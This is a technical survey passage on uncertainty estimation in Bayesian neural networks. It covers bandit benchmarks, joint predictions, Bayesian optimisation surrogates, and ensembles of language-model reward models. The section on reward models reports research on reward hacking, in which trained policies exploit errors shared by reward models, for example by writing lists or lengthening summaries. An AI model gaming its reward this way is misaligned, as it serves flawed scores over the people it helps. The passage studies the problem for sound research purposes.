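The regret theorems mostly concern worst cases, so they reveal little about how widely used approximations perform. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared many of them on contextual bandits, mostly using Thompson sampling. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the program trained them briefly after every 20 decisions. The main methods were:

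- an exact linear model, with a separate Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs for each action
- a Bayesian last layer, which does the same regression on the features from a trained network's last hidden layer
- an ensemble of ten networks, one of which the program picks at random for each decision
- MC dropout
- mean-field variational inference, using Bayes by Backprop
- SGFS, a stochastic-gradient sampler
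- a greedy network, which has no uncertainty estimate and always picks the action with the highest predicted reward

### Results on real datasets

Riquelme and colleagues turned real datasets into bandit problems. In the mushroom problem, the program receives 22 features of a mushroom and chooses whether to eat it. The reward is 5 for eating a safe mushroom, 5 or −35 with equal probability for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for declining. In Statlog, the program must identify which of seven states a space shuttle's radiator system is in, and one state accounts for about 80% of the examples. In Covertype, it must identify one of seven types of forest cover, and in the financial problem it must choose one of eight stock portfolios.

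The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from picking actions at random, averaged over 50 runs. It shows the versions whose settings the researchers chose in advance.

| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear model | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| Bayesian last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
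| MC dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 |
| Mean-field | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 |
| SGFS | 6.0 | 3.8 | 36.6 | 29.0 |
| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 |

The greedy network had lower regret than the Bayesian last layer and MC dropout on Covertype, and lower regret than MC dropout on the financial problem. Riquelme and colleagues conclude that the randomness of training sometimes provides enough exploration by itself. Mean-field inference did worst on Statlog and Covertype, but it was sensitive to its settings. When they tuned it on Statlog, its regret on Covertype fell from 58% to 39%.

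### The wheel problem

Riquelme and colleagues designed the *wheel bandit* to control how much exploration a problem needs. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first action always gives a reward of about 1.2. Within a distance δ of the centre, the other four give about 1. In the ring beyond δ, the quadrant determines which one of those four gives about 50. The ring contains 75% of the contexts when δ = 0.5 but only 2% when δ = 0.99.

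The last row of the table follows from these rewards. It gives the regret of a program that always picks the first action.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear model | 1.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 57.9 |
| Bayesian last layer | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 52.6 |
| SGFS | 7.6 | 19.3 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| Mean-field | 8.4 | 74.7 | 102.4 | 102.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 5.9 | 90.6 | 102.6 | 101.8 |
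| Greedy network | 25.1 | 89.9 | 104.7 | 104.2 |
| MC dropout | 43.8 | 101.1 | 108.2 | 104.3 |
| Always the first action | 124.4 | 122.5 | 120.1 | 103.7 |

At δ = 0.99, mean-field inference, the ensemble, the greedy network and dropout all came within two percentage points of a program that never explores. Each run began by trying every action three times. The chance that at least one of those trials gave a reward of 50 is 92% at δ = 0.5 but only 6% at δ = 0.99, so in most runs at δ = 0.99 the networks' initial data contained no large reward.

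The Bayesian last layer performed much better. Three trials barely constrain an action's 100 last-layer weights, so the sampled rewards for that action probably varied widely enough to make the program try it again.

### Slow convergence or missing modes

Riquelme and colleagues mainly blame incomplete training for the poor results of variational methods. A bandit algorithm acts after only a few training steps, when the variances in its approximate posterior may still be far from their best values. To test this explanation, they applied Bayes by Backprop to a linear model, for which a formula gives the best mean-field solution. More training between decisions lowered regret, but never to the level achieved with the best mean-field solution. The amount of training also affected regret far more than the difference between that solution and the exact posterior did.

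Mode collapse is a different problem from incomplete training, because even a fully optimised approximation can miss modes. The linear test can't show which problem matters more in a deep network, because a linear model's posterior has only one mode.

The wheel results don't settle the question either. The Bayesian last layer explored well, even though it uses the features of one trained network and so can't cover several functionally distinct feature extractors. The ensemble could in principle have reached several modes, but it got stuck. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that its members mostly agreed because the large reward was so rare. The ensemble may have missed networks in the exact posterior that predict a large reward in the ring, but the experiment had no exact posterior for comparison. A clearer test would train the networks to convergence before every decision and compare approximations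 built from one starting point with those built from several.

The linear models show that variance can be too large as well as too small. Riquelme and colleagues tried two approximations. Mean-field inference makes each weight's variance too small, as in the earlier two-weight example. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ instead keeps each weight's marginal variance but still ignores the correlations, which makes the approximation too wide in some directions.

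On Covertype, the exact linear posterior and the narrow approximation both had a regret of 34%, and the wide approximation had 74%. On Statlog, the first two had 7% and the wide approximation had 28%. The wide approximation often draws combinations of weights that the data rule out, and the program then acts on them. The narrow approximation underestimates the variance, but this did no visible harm on these two datasets.

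### Predictions at several inputs

Calibration tests usually check a model's *marginal* predictions, which concern one input at a time. A good decision can also depend on the model's *joint* predictions, which describe how the outputs at several inputs vary together.

Suppose a program can choose action A, B or C, and C has a known reward of −0.5. The program's predictive distributions for the rewards of A and B are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The two rewards could be independent under one posterior and always equal under another. No test on single inputs can distinguish these posteriors.

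The program tries A and gets −1, without noise. Its next choice depends on the correlation:

| Posterior | Expected reward of B after A pays −1 | Reward of C | Best next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | −0.5 | B |
| Perfectly correlated | −1 | −0.5 | C |

Functionally distinct modes can create such a correlation, for instance if one network predicts high rewards for both actions and another predicts low rewards for both. A model can also get the correlation wrong even when its marginal predictions are correct. For example, the two-layer construction by Foong and colleagues can match any variance function, but all its predictions are perfectly correlated.

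Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give an example in which a system recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The first type is almost certain to like film 1 and dislike film 2, and the second type has the opposite tastes. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance of pleasing an unknown viewer, compared with 50% for films 1 and 2. A system that ranks films individually recommends 3 and 4, which leaves a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither. Recommending 1 and 2 almost guarantees that the viewer likes one of them.

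The bandit example in Wen and colleagues' paper has many arms whose reward is a fair coin flip between 1 and 0, and one that works like the trick coin described earlier, always giving 1 or always giving 0. A good program tries that arm first, but one that relies on marginal predictions can't tell it from the others, and with 100 arms would need about 50 pulls on average to find it. The paper also proves that a version of Thompson sampling has a regret bound that depends on the error in joint predictions.

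### Does joint accuracy predict regret?

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) measured how accurately methods predict labels one at a time and ten together. In each artificial problem, a random neural network with two hidden layers assigns one of two labels to each point on a plane. A method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points and then predicts the labels of new points. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities to the prediction.

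| Method | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| MC dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampler | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is about ten times its marginal loss. The deep ensemble, dropout and mean-field inference did hardly any better on joint predictions. Using more than ten networks in the ensemble made no clear difference. Adding a fixed random function to each network (covered in a later section) cut the ensemble's joint loss by a quarter but did not improve its marginal loss. So random starting weights alone did not give these ensembles good joint predictions.

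*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar pattern on the same benchmark. After tuning, all the methods had similar marginal losses, but attaching a small extra network improved joint predictions with less computation than other methods needed.

Osband and colleagues then ran Thompson sampling on related bandit problems with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. Regret after 50,000 rounds correlated strongly with the joint loss but not significantly with the marginal loss. When they changed the activation function or width of the network that generated the problems, the methods' relative performance on joint loss and on regret stayed much the same.

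This supports the theory, but the experiment was a weak test of whether marginal accuracy matters. The Langevin sampler was too slow for the bandit experiment, and the other methods in the table all had marginal losses of 0.128 or 0.129, so a correlation between marginal loss and regret would have been hard to detect. The results show that methods with equally good marginal predictions can make very different decisions, but they don't show that marginal accuracy is unimportant. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) treats the testbed as a sanity check because its problems are small and artificial.

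### Measuring the correlations themselves

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2021), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, studied correlations in regression. One of their tests was a form of active learning in which the program knows where it will have to make predictions. It picks the label that carries the most information about the function's value at those points. If the label and the function's value are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, that information is

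$$I=-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats, and a correlation of 0.1 gives only 0.005, however uncertain the label itself is.

On artificial data, where the true correlations could be calculated, methods that estimated them more accurately also chose more useful labels. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.76. But in ordinary active learning, the accuracy of a method's variance estimates seemed unrelated to how well it chose labels.

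Wang and colleagues used the same model for the final predictions regardless of which method had chosen the points to label, so differences in the results came only from the choice of points. On real data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), Gaussian processes and deep ensembles generally chose better points than mean-field inference and dropout did.

They also ranked seven methods on eight real datasets. They gave every method the same means and variances, so that only the correlations differed, and scored each method's joint predictions for five related points. With 0 as the best rank and 6 as the worst, the average ranks were 1.8 for HMC, 1.9 for deep ensembles, 2.0 for Gaussian processes, 4.4 for mean-field inference and 4.7 for dropout. Dropout came last even though its marginal predictions scored well.

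Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary joint likelihood adds little to marginal scores because randomly chosen points are almost uncorrelated. Wen and colleagues disagree, and prove that a small joint error guarantees good decisions. Both can be right, because ten random points on a plane often lie close together. The testbed can therefore detect errors in correlations that a random batch from a dataset with many input dimensions would not reveal.

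The two studies also reach different conclusions about deep ensembles, perhaps because they used different amounts of training data. The testbed includes training sets with only a few examples, and random prior functions helped most when data were scarce. Wang and colleagues trained on a fifth of each dataset.

### What Bayesian optimisation needs from a surrogate

Bayesian optimisation usually works with little data, because each evaluation is expensive. A common acquisition function is the *expected improvement* over the best value found so far, $f_{\text{best}}$:

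$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f(x)-f_{\text{best}})\big]=\sigma(x)\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\big],\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-f_{\text{best}}}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the surrogate's mean and standard deviation, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of a standard Gaussian. The second expression assumes a Gaussian prediction.

Suppose a familiar point has a predicted mean 0.01 below the best value and a standard deviation of 0.1. An unexplored point has a mean 1 below the best value and a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is 0.035 at the familiar point and 0.083 at the unexplored one, so the program chooses the unexplored point. If the surrogate makes both standard deviations ten times too small, the expected improvements fall to 0.0008 and about $10^{-25}$, and the program chooses the familiar point instead.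 Uniform overconfidence can change the choice here because the program weighs uncertainty against the predicted mean. It doesn't affect active learning that only ranks inputs by uncertainty.

### Neural surrogates against Gaussian processes

Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared standard Gaussian processes with six kinds of neural surrogate, including HMC, a deep ensemble of five networks, a linearised Laplace approximation and *deep kernel learning*, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. They also tested the infinite-width network, which is a Gaussian process with a different measure of similarity between inputs. The problems included standard test functions, the control of a simulated lunar lander and the placement of mobile network coverage.

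No surrogate was best on most problems. HMC was generally the best method for approximating the posterior of a finite network, and it performed about as well as a Gaussian process on many of the standard test functions. On the realistic problems, neural surrogates did clearly better at pest control, while Gaussian processes did better at mobile coverage and the lunar lander. Deep kernel learning was among the weaker methods when Li and colleagues combined the scores from all experiments, although their abstract describes it as relatively competitive.

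Infinite-width networks did best on problems with many inputs, including one that involved setting more than 6,000 weights of a small image classifier. Li and colleagues also measured how well each prior fitted 1,000 random points from the Ackley test function. The standard Gaussian process had the higher log marginal likelihood with 10 inputs (−1,464 against −1,824), but the infinite-width network had the higher one with 100 inputs (−2,457 against −4,132).

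A surrogate can find better values because its mean predictions are better, so ranking surrogates by the values they find doesn't reliably show which has the best uncertainty estimates. Li and colleagues built hybrid surrogates that took the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. On problems with more inputs, combining HMC's mean with the Gaussian process's uncertainty worked best, which suggests that HMC's advantage there came from its mean predictions.

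### Why deep ensembles did badly

Deep ensembles consistently did worse than the other surrogates on the standard test functions, and on two of them they stopped improving at noticeably lower values. Adding more networks changed little. Li and colleagues found that an ensemble's uncertainty could fall when it had less training data, which is the opposite of what exploration requires.

Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks on one of the problems where the ensemble had failed and measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. With little data, the loss stayed relatively flat along this line and the two networks' weights were more alike. With more data, the networks ended up in more distinct basins. Standard benchmarks for Bayesian optimisation rarely use more than about 600 evaluations, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. When they started a problem with 2,000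 evaluations and continued to 3,000, the ensemble performed much better.

They attribute the failure to the difficulty of finding diverse modes with limited data. The flat loss suggests a slightly different explanation. With few data points, the posterior may be one broad region rather than several separate peaks, and five trained networks may cover too little of it. The problem would then be closer to underestimated variance than to missing modes, and training from more random starts would not necessarily help.

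### Unequal computation

None of the main comparisons above gave every method the same computation. Riquelme and colleagues trained up to ten networks for the ensemble and one for most other methods, and the Langevin sampler in the testbed needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods there. Li and colleagues compared surrogates after the same number of evaluations, which makes sense when each evaluation means making a new material, but a website that must choose a story within milliseconds may need a different method.

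These studies also date from 2018 to 2023, so their rankings may not hold for newer methods. Osband and colleagues left the method that was most accurate on their testbed out of the bandit experiment because it required too much computation. If recent samplers need only about as much computation as ordinary training, as Sommer and Rügamer argue, researchers could now include them in such tests.

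## Large pretrained models and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far were small by current standards. In several experiments, separately trained copies of a larger network disagreed less than copies of a smaller one, even though a larger network has more ways to fit the same data.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks widen

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the number of hidden units and training images. They measured disagreement by the average BALD score on test images, for ensembles of ten networks and for MC dropout. On MNIST, disagreement fell with more training data, as expected, but also with more hidden units. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak. They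 call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". The larger networks were no less accurate than the smaller ones.

In the hole, disagreement was higher for familiar photographs than for unfamiliar pictures of house numbers more than half the time, so it was worse than chance at telling them apart. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, which the hole doesn't explain.

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) repeated the MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten networks, the narrowest of which had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The table compares the digits with pictures of clothing, which the networks were not trained on. The last column gives the probability that a picture of clothing gets a higher BALD score than a digit.

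| Width relative to the narrowest | Extra BALD on clothing | Extra predictive entropy on clothing | Clothing ranked above digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.482 | 82.4% |
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.329 | 84.2% |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.275 | 84.8% |

The difference in BALD nearly halved, but the ranking improved slightly. A program that only ranks inputs by disagreement would therefore do no worse here, but one that compares disagreement with a fixed threshold might stop collecting labels too early.

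### A wide network as an average of smaller ones

Kirsch's proposed explanation starts with ensembles of ensembles, which divide many trained networks into groups and average the predictions within each group. As with the ensemble of dropout networks, the total disagreement among the networks splits into disagreement between groups and disagreement within them. As the groups grow, their averages converge to the same prediction, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero and only the disagreement within them remains. Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of different sizes, from single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about images of house numbers, and their disagreement became modestly less useful for distinguishing those images from CIFAR-10 images.

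For example, suppose half of all trained networks give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The BALD score across individual networks is 0.92 bits, as before. The averages of groups of 100 networks mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the BALD score across groups is about 0.007 bits. The predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but the uncertainty now looks like noise in the label. Selecting by BALD across groups would skip this input, while selecting by predictive entropy would not.

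Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, because each layer sums over many units. In one test, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide MNIST network by learning which of its weights to keep. These smaller networks disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. But the extraction procedure favoured keeping different weights for each small network, which may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that the result doesn't prove the hypothesis.

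Averaging can't fully explain the table either. If wide networks only averaged the predictions of smaller ones, the predictive entropy would stay the same, but the extra entropy on clothing fell by 43%.

Kirsch also relates the hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, and argues that all random starts lead to the same function in that limit. This needs a qualification. For regression with squared error, the trained function is

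$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}-f_0(X)\big)$$

where $f_0$ is the random function before training, $X$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the training inputs and targets, and the architecture fixes $\mathbf{k}$ and $K$. Networks with different $f_0$ can still disagree away from the data, unless their outputs before training are close to zero.

### Knowledge or overconfidence

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that low disagreement in larger networks comes from the approximation of the posterior, not from having learned more from the same data. They prove that under the exact posterior, an extra labelled example lowers BALD at any other input on average, by an amount equal to the mutual information between the two labels, which is never negative. But when they enlarged the training set for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 step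 by step, average disagreement fell in only 42% of the steps.

The proof averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictive distribution, so the rule can fail on real labels if the model is wrong. The proof also concerns the amount of data, not the size of the network. As the networks were enlarged, disagreement within deep ensembles rose in none of the steps on MNIST, 17% of the steps on SVHN and 15% on CIFAR-10, but Fellaji and colleagues have no comparable proof that it should have risen.

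Their own example suggests that the expected effect of size depends on the prior. In Bayesian linear regression with $k$ uncorrelated features, $n$ data points, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each weight, the average epistemic variance is

$$\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

This grows in proportion to $k$ if $\sigma_0^2$ is fixed. If the prior variance is instead $1/k$, as in a sensible network prior, which shrinks with width, the epistemic variance never exceeds 1, so a much larger model needn't be much more uncertain.

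The clearest case of overconfidence is in ensembles of large networks trained on few photographs. The networks can't have learned enough to justify their agreement, which is misleading on unfamiliar images. On MNIST, accuracy stayed stable and the ranking improved slightly, so some of the drop in disagreement may reflect what the networks learned. Determining how much would require comparing the ensembles with an exact posterior, which none of these experiments did.

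### Fine-tuned copies share their errors

Developers of language models usually pretrain one large model on a huge collection of text and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. The easiest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune several copies of the pretrained model. The copies start with the same weights, except sometimes for a new final layer, so they share the same features, and fine-tuning on a small dataset changes those features only a little. If the pretrained model represents a helpful answer and a neatly formatted but useless one in nearly the same way, every copy will tend to give the two answers similar scores.

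A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives each response a score. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the scores, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An ensemble of reward models offers some protection if its members make different errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two ways of making ensemble members differ. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per size and task, all with similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

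In one task, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same summary.

| Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 43% | 26% |

Models with the same pretraining agreed much more often, although agreement didn't increase with size. At least by this measure, then, scale doesn't always reduce disagreement the way it does in wide image classifiers.

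Reward models also tend to overrate the summaries they pick. At the largest size, chosen summaries received an average score of 2.88 from the model that picked them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Rescoring with models that shared the same pretraining therefore exposed less than half of the overrating that rescoring with separately pretrained models did.

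Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, and it preferred the summary picked by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies and 90.0% with an ensemble of five separately pretrained models. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the errors of the models it judged. With a different language model as the judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but more reward hacking was visible after reinforcement learning.

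Separate pretraining didn't eliminate the problem. After reinforcement learning against a separately pretrained ensemble, a dialogue model wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. A summarisation model doubled the length of its summaries. A third model, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the ensemble members scored these changes highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The members had different seeds but shared the same source of pretraining text and the same preference data.

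### Why scores can't reveal a shared error

Later theoretical work explains why adding members doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start with $J$ judges whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$. The error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)$$

With five judges, this is $0.2\sigma^2$ if their errors are uncorrelated and $0.6\sigma^2$ if the correlation is 0.5. In the second case, even a thousand judges would only reduce it to $0.5\sigma^2$.

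The judges' disagreement contains no information about the error they share. If five judges all score lists one point too high, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if lists really were one point better. More generally, one can add any function to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score. Afrin and Shihab conclude that distinguishing these cases requires outside information or further assumptions.

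Searching through more responses makes shared errors more harmful. If the error in the judges' mean score has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the best-scoring of $K$ responses is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. For 64 responses and five judges whose errors each have standard deviation 1, this bound is 1.3 if the errors are uncorrelated and 2.2 if their pairwise correlation is 0.5.

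Reinforcement learning can amplify a shared error much more strongly. It usually includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, and the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. One undeserved point of reward for answers with lists multiplies the odds of those answers by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 for $\lambda=1$ and 55 for $\lambda=0.25$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, using it leads to the same performance as using the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share errors, reward hacking persists.

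Nor does a more cautious way of combining the scores help with a fully shared error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the ensemble. A large $\beta$ gives the mean score and a small $\beta$ gives the lowest. If four members score a response 1 and the fifth scores it −1, the result is close to 0.6 for large $\beta$, 0.18 for $\beta=1$ and close to −1 for small $\beta$. If all five wrongly give it 1, the result is 1 for every $\beta$. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation test with the largest models, taking the lowest score did slightly worse than taking the mean (88.3% against 90.0%).

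Another approach is to let the policy reflect uncertainty about the reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the policy chooses the best actions under each plausible reward function in proportion to that function's weight. When an ensemble of noisy judges scored answers to mathematics problems, this method was more robust than ordinary training and two cautious rules, which used the minimum score and the mean score minus the standard deviation. The method still depends on the ensemble containing the right reward function.

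### Choosing what people should compare

Collecting human preferences is slow, so asking only about the most informative pairs of responses would help. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with an ensemble of reward models fine-tuned from one language model with 417 million parameters. Each member had a new, randomly initialized final layer and was trained on a different random half of the data. For each query, the program chose one of 16 random pairs of summaries, until it had 4,096 comparisons.

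Over five runs, none of three selection rules was significantly better than random choice. The rules were to choose the pair with the least certain prediction, to choose the pair on which the members disagreed most, and to pick a random member and choose the pair it scored highest, which is a form of Thompson sampling.

The first rule may have favoured examples with noisy labels, as plain entropy does in active learning, because people often disagree about which summary is better. Disagreement between ensemble members should avoid this problem, but it predicted error poorly. Gleave and Irving estimated the error by using a model trained on all the preference data as a stand-in for the true probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspect the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and they propose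 pretraining several.

That diagnosis fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results, but neither experiment tested whether separately pretrained models choose better pairs. The program may also have had little room to improve because it could only choose from existing pairs, 16 at a time. Better error predictions might not have helped either, since Paplhám and colleagues found that choosing images by their true error often did worse than choosing them at random.

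Gleave and Irving contrast their result with earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, who used a similar ensemble for simulated robots and Atari games. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement improved efficiency in about three quarters of those tasks.

A more recent positive result comes from SAVE, a method for robot policies built on pretrained vision and language models. SAVE requests demonstrations of household tasks on which at least two separately pretrained policies disagree. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its original evaluation, SAVE needed at least 22% fewer new demonstrations than the alternatives.

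Keller and colleagues replaced this disagreement with a score from a single policy. The score uses the variance of a Gaussian process to measure how well the existing demonstrations cover a new situation. It was competitive with an ensemble of two policies at choosing demonstrations, so the gain doesn't seem to require several posterior modes. Keller and colleagues caution that their benchmark mainly tests whether a score can identify tasks with few demonstrations, and is much less informative about situations within a task.

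### When a language model's answers narrow

A language model can also become overconfident in a way that doesn't involve a posterior over its weights. A common way to measure its uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. All the answers come from one set of weights and differ only because of random sampling, so their spread describes that model's output distribution, not disagreement among plausible models.

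Reinforcement learning can narrow this distribution. In training with *verifiable rewards*, the model generates answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. If each correct answer earns 1 and each incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward for a problem is

$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observe that this is a linear function of the probabilities. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1, so $J$ reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where one correct answer has probability 1. Nothing in the objective penalises this unless developers add a term that favours variety.

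Ma and colleagues claim that every optimal solution has this form, but they prove only that such a solution exists. When there are two correct answers, giving each a probability of 0.5 also achieves the maximum.

The solution a model reaches depends on its training dynamics. In a simple model with a separate logit for each answer, the expected gradient raises the logit of a correct answer at the rate $\pi(y)(1-J)$. Suppose the only two correct answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, so $J = 0.6$. Their logits rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.08, so the more common answer pulls further ahead even though both earn the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the narrowing to this feedback and not to the binary reward alone.

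One benchmark consists of problems with many correct solutions, where a program can check whether two solutions are really different. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the probability that two correct answers differ fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of problem. On one set of 128 programming problems, the number the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22.

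The commercial models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One kind of problem asked the model to colour a graph so that connected points had different colours. The model answered each of 128 such problems eight times, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On several kinds of problem, the model missed most of the known solutions even when asked up to 512 times. The researchers had no version of the model from before reinforcement learning, so they couldn't determine how much of this lack of variety came from that training.

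Repeating one correct solution does no harm if the user needs only one, but the model may become just as consistent when it is wrong, which would make its uncertainty estimates misleading. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested it on a competition exam. Training raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also rose, but confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 0.36 after training, up from 0.31 before.

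They also show why training for accuracy can work against calibration. If the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, making correct answers more likely also raises its average confidence. In an overconfident model, the update for accuracy therefore conflicts with the update that would reduce confidence.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the entropy of its answers is 0.97 bits. If training on other problems sharpens its output until it always answers A, the entropy falls to zero, although the model has learned nothing about this question. A program that selects questions on which the model's answers vary would then skip this one, whether or not A is correct.

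Varied answers can also mislead a program that uses agreement among samples to judge uncertainty. A model that spreads its answers evenly over six correct colourings has an entropy of 2.6 bits but is never wrong. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret when a problem has several correct solutions, unless the program can check the answers or recognise them as equally good.

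## Detecting and repairing missing uncertainty

An approximate posterior can miss most of the true posterior and still score well on the usual quality measures, because those measures use samples from the approximation itself.

### Why a model's own samples don't reveal a missing mode

The evidence lower bound equals $\log p(D)$ minus the divergence between $q$ and the posterior. If $q$ reproduces 13% of the posterior exactly and omits the rest, the bound is about 2 nats below $\log p(D)$. But nobody knows $\log p(D)$ for a network of realistic size, so a bound of −502 could come from a perfect approximation when $\log p(D)$ is −502, or from one that misses 87% of the posterior when $\log p(D)$ is −500.

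Another common measure is the *effective sample size*. For each weight setting $w_i$ drawn from $q$, the program computes the ratio $r_i=p(D\mid w_i)\,p(w_i)/q(w_i)$ and then, for $n$ samples,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the $n$ draws, is 1 if all the importance ratios are equal and close to $1/n$ if one of them dominates. Suppose $q$ reproduces only a part of the posterior that holds a fraction $c$ of its mass. On that part, $q$ is the posterior density divided by $c$, so every ratio equals $c\,p(D)$. The fraction is then exactly 1, however small $c$ is.

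*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) confirmed, on a 16-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, that effective sample size can be high even when a sampler misses most of the probability mass. A sampler that reproduced one component had an effective sample size of about 0.99 while missing 87% of the mass. Normalising flows that had learned two of the eight components had effective sample sizes between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78% to 87%.

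The effective sample size does fall if $q$ reaches every mode but in the wrong proportions, because the ratios then differ between modes. Comparing the average ratio with a separate estimate of $p(D)$ has the opposite weakness, since it reveals modes that $q$ never reaches but not wrong proportions. In Xu's tests, this comparison showed nothing missing even when a sampler had put up to 64% of the mass in the wrong modes.

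### Searching for the missing modes

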